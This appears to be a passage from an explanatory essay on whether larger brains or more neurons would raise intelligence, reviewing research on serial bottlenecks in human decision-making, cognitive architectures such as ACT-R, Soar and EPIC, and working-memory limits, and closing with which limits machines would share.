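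*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar figure from a single study of 18,426 people aged 44 to 81. After correction for age and sex, brain volume had a correlation of 0.276 with general intelligence, so it accounts for less than 8% of the variation. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation (roughly 10%) larger than average would score about four IQ points above average.

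The correlation between brain size and IQ could arise because some families have both larger brains and better schools or food. Lee and Morris (2025), in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods*, cite evidence against this explanation. Within families, the sibling with the larger brain tends to have the higher IQ.

Genetic studies help show whether brain size affects intelligence or the reverse. If a larger brain makes people more intelligent, gene variants that enlarge the brain should also raise intelligence. Variants that raise intelligence need not enlarge the brain, since they could work in other ways, such as improving the connections between neurons. Lee and Morris report that all 24 variants most clearly linked to larger brains were also linked to higher IQ. Of 243 variants linked to higher IQ, only 151, or 62%, were linked to larger brains.

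Lee and Morris conclude that the effect of brain size is probably causal, but add that the pattern weakened when larger studies identified more variants. Brain volume may be a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions.

Comparing men and women also shows that brain volume does not fully explain differences in intelligence. Men's brains are larger by about 1.4 standard deviations. If volume predicted intelligence between the sexes as it does within each sex, men would score nearly six IQ points higher on average. But there is little or no difference in average intelligence, probably because other features of the brain compensate.

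### Counting neurons

Across species, brain size can be a poor guide to the number of neurons. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) dissolved half a whale's brain into a uniform suspension and counted the cell nuclei in samples of it. The whole brain weighed 2.7 kilograms, roughly twice as much as a human brain. But its cerebral cortex, the outer part most involved in complex thought, had about 3.2 billion neurons, compared with an average of 16 billion in people.

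The count comes from one animal and contradicts an earlier estimate of 12.8 billion for the same species. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues argue that the earlier researchers counted too few cells, at most 215 neurons per brain, to account for differences between regions. The new figure fits what the team found in hoofed mammals, which are close relatives of whales.

*The elephant brain in numbers* (2014) gives 5.6 billion cortical neurons for the African elephant, compared with about 8 billion for the chimpanzee and 9 billion for the gorilla and orangutan. Yet the elephant has far more neurons in total than a person. Its cerebellum, a region heavily involved in movement, has about 45 neurons for every one in its cortex, or some 250 billion, while the entire human brain has about 86 billion. If the number of neurons explains human intelligence, their location in the brain must matter too.

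Birds provide evidence that the number of neurons matters more than brain volume. Crows and their relatives perform about as well on some tests as primates with much larger brains, and *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (2017) attributes this to the two groups having similar numbers of neurons in corresponding parts of the brain. But researchers have only recently begun to give comparable tests to many species, and species differ in their senses, bodies and ways of life.

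People also differ greatly in how many neurons they have. *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024) summarises three studies of the human cortex, each of which found that some people had about twice as many neurons as others, or more. The methods these studies used to count neurons require the brain itself, so researchers can't use them to compare neuron counts with test scores in thousands of living volunteers, as they can with brain volume.

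### A brain ten times as large

In Cox's sample, the average brain had a volume of about 1,168 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation of 111. A brain ten times that size would be about 95 standard deviations above the mean. At four IQ points per standard deviation, a person with that brain would have an IQ about 380 points above average, but this figure means little because IQ is only defined by comparing people with one another.

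A different curve fits people equally well but predicts a very different gain. If each 10% increase over the previous size added four points, a brain ten times larger would gain only about 100 points. For brains within 20% of the average size, which includes nearly everyone, the two predictions differ by less than two points. Test scores are too noisy and depend on too many other things for such a small difference to show which curve is right, let alone whether either holds beyond the human range.

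The small correlation doesn't show that a huge increase in brain size would have a small effect, either. Brain size accounts for little of the variation in intelligence between people partly because most people's brains are similar in size. In the same way, if every runner in a race wore nearly identical shoes, the shoes would explain little about who won, even if running barefoot would make a difference.

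A tenfold increase in working memory could also run into limits that barely affect the differences between people today. In Frischkorn and Oberauer's simplest model, a person with room for 40 rules would no longer fail an item for lack of space. But in real reasoning, that person would still have to find the right rules and work out how they fit together.

Larger brains tend to pack their neurons less densely. Under the patterns that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give, a primate brain ten times as heavy as another would have about 7.7 times as many neurons, and a hoofed mammal's would have about six times as many. If the heavier brain had the same shape, it would also be 2.2 times as wide, so signals would take more than twice as long to cross it unless its nerve fibres carried them faster.

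## Why a parallel brain thinks in series

A larger brain would have more neurons working at the same time. But the ordinary human brain already has about 86 billion, and people still seem to make only about one deliberate decision at a time. For example, few people can plan a speech while multiplying 17 by 24, though most can plan one while walking.

### The delay between two decisions

Psychologists study this limit with simple tasks. In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and says whether it was high or low. A moment later a letter appears, and the person presses the key that goes with it. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviews decades of such experiments. The first response usually takes about as long as normal. The second gets slower as the gap between the signals shrinks, often by nearly a millisecond for every millisecond taken off the gap. The delay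 appears even when one signal is a sound and the other a picture, and even when people give one response with the voice and the other with a foot, so competition for the same senses or muscles can't explain it.

The pattern suggests that some stage between perceiving and moving handles only one task at a time. Suppose a person needs 100 milliseconds to perceive a signal, 150 to choose a response and 100 to make it, for a total of 350. If two signals arrive together, the person perceives both at once, but the second choice has to wait until the first ends at 250 milliseconds. The second response then comes at 500 milliseconds, 150 later than usual. If the signals are 50 milliseconds apart, the delay falls to 100, and if they are 150 or more apart, there is no delay. By Amdahl's law, overlapping such tasks could speed them up by a factor of at most 350/150, or about 2.3, however many there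 are.

Pashler compares the bottleneck to a bank with one teller. A customer who lingers at the window delays the next customer, but one who counts the money after leaving the window does not. Experimenters can therefore locate the bottleneck by lengthening one stage at a time. In one experiment, making the first response a sequence of three key presses instead of one added 489 milliseconds to the time it took to finish, but delayed the second response by only 64 milliseconds, so most of the movement happens outside the bottleneck. Recognising familiar things also happens outside it, since people could search a brief display for a green T almost as well while choosing a response to a tone. Choosing a response, looking up a fact in memory and rotating a shape in the mind all go through the bottleneck, so people do them one at a time.

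These experiments locate the bottleneck but don't explain it. The brain might have only one mechanism for choosing, or several that inhibit one another.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how fast people turn information into behaviour. A *bit* is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. The paper counts only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. A fast typist makes ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

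People take in information slowly even before they act on it, so slow fingers are not the main reason for the low rate. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded studied his cube for about 5.5 seconds before he started. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in 18 bits per second. The estimates in the survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects. The colour-sensitive cells in one eye can send about 1.6 billion bits per second, and a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second.

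Zheng and Meister argue that seeing a whole scene in rich detail at a glance, a common objection to their estimate, is an illusion, because vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze and people can look wherever they want detail. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, accepts the estimate for conscious tasks, but told The New York Times (2024) that it would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that control standing and walking. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, also thinks the figure covers only high-level choices. Turning one face of a cube is a single choice, but the hand and the lower levels of the nervous system have to coordinate many muscles to do it. Jiang considers it an open empirical question whether the brain also has a faster inner stream of plans.

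The estimate of ten bits per second also doesn't measure the computation behind each choice. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then picks one of 32 moves has produced five bits, or less than 0.01 per second, but may have examined hundreds of positions. Someone who made simple choices twice as fast would double their throughput but would not necessarily solve harder problems.

The brain does not seem to be short of storage space. Zheng and Meister estimate that its connections could hold about 50 terabytes, while a person who took in 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years would accumulate less than 4 gigabytes. The lower figure assumes that nothing gets into long-term memory by a faster, unconscious route. They consider such a route conceivable but know of no convincing proposal for one.

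### A hundred steps in half a second

In the early 1980s the computer scientist Jerome Feldman argued that the brain must be highly parallel because neurons are slow. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, and people can recognise a face or understand a word in about half a second. At 5 milliseconds per step, that allows only about 100 steps in series. Conventional computer programs for such tasks needed millions, so the brain must do many operations at once in each step.

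The count is rough, because some neurons signal with a precision of about a millisecond and one neuron may do more in a step than a logic gate does. It also applies only to quick acts. The brain uses its own results as input, as a recurrent network does, so it can take more serial steps when it has more time. An hour of thought allows 720,000 steps of 5 milliseconds each. Extra neurons would let the brain do more in parallel at each step but would not add steps.

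Some thinking has to be serial. In long multiplication, for example, each stage needs the result of the one before. But this doesn't explain why a person can't follow two unrelated lines of thought at once. Zheng and Meister give the example of chess grandmasters, who consider possible moves one at a time. Several processors could evaluate those moves in parallel, and a player who could do the same would have a large advantage under time pressure.

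### ACT-R, Soar and EPIC

A *cognitive architecture* is a computer model of the mental machinery that a person's many skills are thought to share. ACT-R, Soar and EPIC all represent skills as rules, such as "if the tone is high, press the left key", but they differ in how much can happen at the same time.

Byrne and Anderson (2001), in *Serial Modules in Parallel*, describe a version of ACT-R with separate modules for seeing, hearing, speaking and moving the hands. The modules run in parallel, but each does roughly one thing at a time. The central part applies one rule per cycle of 50 milliseconds. In one of their models, pressing a key in response to a tone takes 405 milliseconds:

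- 50 for a rule that directs attention to the tone
- 95 for the hearing module to recognise it
- 50 for a rule that chooses the key
- 150 to prepare the movement
- 60 to start moving and close the key

The central part is busy for only 100 of the 405 milliseconds and could spend the rest on another task.

Soar also commits to one action at a time. In each cycle of about 50 milliseconds, it proposes possible actions, selects one and applies it. At a junction in a maze, for example, it might propose every branch but can take only one. *thinking about parallel computing for thinking*, a blog post by scijones, who works with Soar, reports that the software runs largely on a single processor core. The post suggests that some serial bottleneck may be unavoidable for complex decisions.

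In EPIC, every rule whose conditions hold can act in the same cycle, so the model can select two responses at once, but its eyes, hands and voice can each do only one thing at a time. In this model, the delay in Pashler's experiments comes from a strategy of selecting the second response but holding it back until the first is under way, because experimenters usually tell people to respond to the first signal first.

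Researchers can test these theories by making the second choice harder, for example by jumbling the order of the keys that match positions on a screen. If choices happen strictly in turn, the extra difficulty should add the same delay whatever the gap between the signals. If EPIC is right, part of the harder choice should happen while the model holds back its response, so the difficulty should add less delay when the gap is short. In 1999 supporters of EPIC reported this pattern. In one experiment, the added delay fell from 150 milliseconds at a long gap to 100 at a short one, and in another it fell from about 90 to 40.

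Byrne and Anderson reproduced these results in ACT-R with one rule per cycle, giving their model the same strategy of holding back the second response. While the hand or voice prepares the first response, the central part is free to make the second choice. The results therefore don't show whether people can make two choices at once, because they fit both a parallel centre and a serial one that is often idle. Byrne and Anderson also ran three experiments with more demanding mental work, and found that people did not overlap the thinking for the two tasks.

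### What practice changes

*Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues, 2001), by supporters of EPIC, tested whether practice removes the delay. Eight students learned to say "one", "two" or "three" for a low, medium or high tone, and to press one of three keys for the position of a letter. On some trials the tone and the letter came at once. Neither task had priority, and the students earned money for fast, correct responses to both. The table gives average response times in milliseconds, excluding one student who made too many errors.

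| Task | Second session, alone → together | Fifth session, alone → together |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the tone | 604 → 725 | 445 → 456 |
| Pressing the key | 306 → 352 | 279 → 283 |

After about 2,000 trials of each task, the delay from doing both at once had almost disappeared. The researchers then told the same students to give the tone priority and always answer it first, and the delay came back. At least some of the delay in the standard experiments may therefore come from the instructions.

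ACT-R can explain the result too. In Byrne and Anderson's model of the experiment, the central part chooses the key while the hearing module is still recognising the tone, then chooses the word while the hand prepares to move. Neither choice has to wait, because the two never need the central part at the same time.

Schumacher and colleagues tried to rule out such lucky timing by making the key task harder, so that the two tasks took about equally long. Of 11 new students, five learned to do both with almost no delay, two had a moderate delay and four still had a large one. The researchers attribute these differences to how cautious or daring the students' strategies were. But even the five best students were 14 milliseconds slower on average when they did both tasks. A serial centre could produce this result if practice had cut each choice to one cycle of 50 milliseconds. Waiting for the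 other task would then delay one of the two responses by at most 50 milliseconds, or 25 when averaged over both.

Practice can thus make the bottleneck, if it exists, too brief to matter in simple tasks. There is much less reason to think people can work on two unfamiliar problems at once, because such problems need many choices and memory lookups that practice has not shortened.

### Energy and interference

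The number of choices people can make at once is a separate matter from the number of items they can keep in mind, usually about four chunks. Edward Awh, who studies working memory, calls the reason for that limit "the million-dollar question" in University of Chicago's *Can you improve your working memory and attention?*

The brain may think in series to save energy. It uses about a fifth of a resting adult's energy, and extra activity would require more food. But making a second decision at the same time need not use much more energy. Zheng and Meister cite a model circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many results from experiments on simple decisions in monkeys. Hundreds of these circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Energy is a better explanation if holding an item in mind requires activity across much of the brain.

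Another possibility is that items interfere with one another. Suppose a memory has 50 units, and each item switches on five of them. With four random items in memory, about 34% of the units are on. The chance that all five units of a given absent item are on, making it seem present, is then about 0.5%. With eight items, 57% of the units are on and the chance rises to 6%.

More units would help this memory. With 100 units and ten per item, the chance of a mistake with eight items falls to about 0.4%, slightly lower than with four items in the smaller memory. But extra units don't solve every kind of interference. If a person sees a red square and a blue circle, the units for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" are all on. The same four would be on for a blue square and a red circle, so the brain also has to record which features belong together.

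### Why shared knowledge makes tasks collide

Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues have a different explanation for why people do one task at a time. They argue that the brain learns faster by using the same internal representations for many tasks, but that these tasks then interfere with each other when done at the same time.

A small network might receive a printed word and the colour of its ink, and respond by speaking or by pressing a key. It would then have four tasks: saying the word, saying the colour, pressing a key for the word, and pressing a key for the colour. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) describes a network of this general type. Extra inputs indicate which task to do and influence the hidden units and the outputs. Switching on two of these inputs sets the network two tasks at once.

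Suppose the hidden layer has one group of units for the word and one for the colour, and each group connects to both speech and the keys. Once the colour group has learned to recognise turquoise, the network can use that learning for both speech and key presses. Suppose the network then receives the word RED in green ink, with instructions to say the word and press the key for the colour. Both groups and both outputs are active at once, so speech and the keys each receive "red" from one group and "green" from the other. If the network does the tasks in turn, only one group and one output are active at a time, so the signals don't conflict.

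A network with a separate hidden group for each task could do both at once, because the group that links words to speech would have no connection to the keys. But it would have to learn turquoise twice. With ten kinds of input and ten kinds of response, there are 100 tasks. A shared design needs ten hidden groups but can do only one task at a time, while a separate design needs 100 groups and can do up to ten tasks at once.

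*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) treats this as a choice between learning quickly and doing tasks in parallel later. Suppose separate routes for two tasks take 1,800 extra practice trials of one second each, and then save 0.15 seconds each time the tasks are done together. The time saved exceeds the practice time only after 12,000 uses, so for most pairs of tasks it is better to share a route and take turns. On this view, the brain's control system restricts people to one task at a time to prevent conflict, not because control has run out of capacity. The theory also suggests that practice may have helped Schumacher's students by developing separate routes, though the experiments did not test this.

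This explanation is incomplete, because a brain could avoid conflict by having two copies of the same network. Zheng and Meister point out that the human prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and control, has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies, and ask why it can't run a few tasks side by side. The brain may have no way to copy what one network has learned into another, so each network would have to learn everything separately.

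### Whether one parameter sets the limit

In a 2019 post listed on the *working memory* page of the online forum LessWrong, a user called Liron asked whether a simple parameter controls human working memory capacity and whether evolution has set it "tragically low". The reasoning is that if the brain holds items in several similar units, a brain with more of those units should hold more items.

*The Working Memory Hypothesis re: Intellectual Progress*, a draft post on the same forum, argues that people can form a new concept only if they can hold all its parts in mind at once. On this view, nobody could grasp an idea with 30 parts until someone found a way to group them. Whiteboards and better explanations help people work around the limit, but the draft's guess is that even with writing, nobody can work with more than about ten chunks.

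A common reply is that relations grow much faster than items. Going from four items to eight raises the number of pairs from 6 to 28 and the number of subsets from 16 to 256. This growth is a problem if the brain has to check every combination, or if every pair of items can interfere. Checking 28 pairs shouldn't strain billions of neurons, but checking all subsets soon becomes impossible for any machine as items are added. A computer that checks a billion billion combinations per second could cover every pair among 1.4 billion items in one second, but every subset of only 59.

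The same growth is useful when a solution depends on a relation among several items and the thinker doesn't know which ones. Someone who can hold four facts at a time needs at least six rounds to see every pair among eight facts together, 14 rounds to see every group of three, and 70 to see every group of four. Someone who can hold all eight needs only one round, though they still have to notice the right relation. They don't have to check all 256 subsets to find it, because knowledge of the subject usually rules most of them out. So although the combinatorial reply is a good argument against examining every subset of a thousand items, it doesn't explain well why the limit would be as low as four.

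It is unknown whether a single parameter sets the limit. Doubling the units in the 50-unit memory was enough to double its capacity, but a brain would also have to keep features correctly paired and prevent the extra items from triggering conflicting responses. If capacity is small mainly because shared representations interfere with each other, a person with more capacity might make more mistakes unless control improved too.

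### Which limits a machine would share

Any reasoner has to take steps that depend on one another in order, and none can examine every subset of a long list. An agent with one body also has to choose one movement at a time. Zheng and Meister suggest that serial thought began this way, because the first nervous systems steered animals that could be in only one place at a time. A swarm of agents can act in many places at once, but its members still have to reconcile what they know to pursue a common goal. scijones suspects that reconciling it could become a serial bottleneck.

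Brains have slow neurons, a working memory limited to about four chunks, and a fixed supply of energy. A machine can use faster parts and more power, and a language model's context window holds far more than four chunks, though the model doesn't always use them well.

In any single network that mixes the activity of several tasks, sharing knowledge between the tasks conflicts with running them in parallel. A computer can avoid this conflict because it stores what a network has learned, its weights, separately from the activity of each task, so it can use one set of weights for dozens of conversations at once. In a brain, the connections that store knowledge belong to the same cells that carry the activity, so two thoughts that need the same cells may have to take turns.
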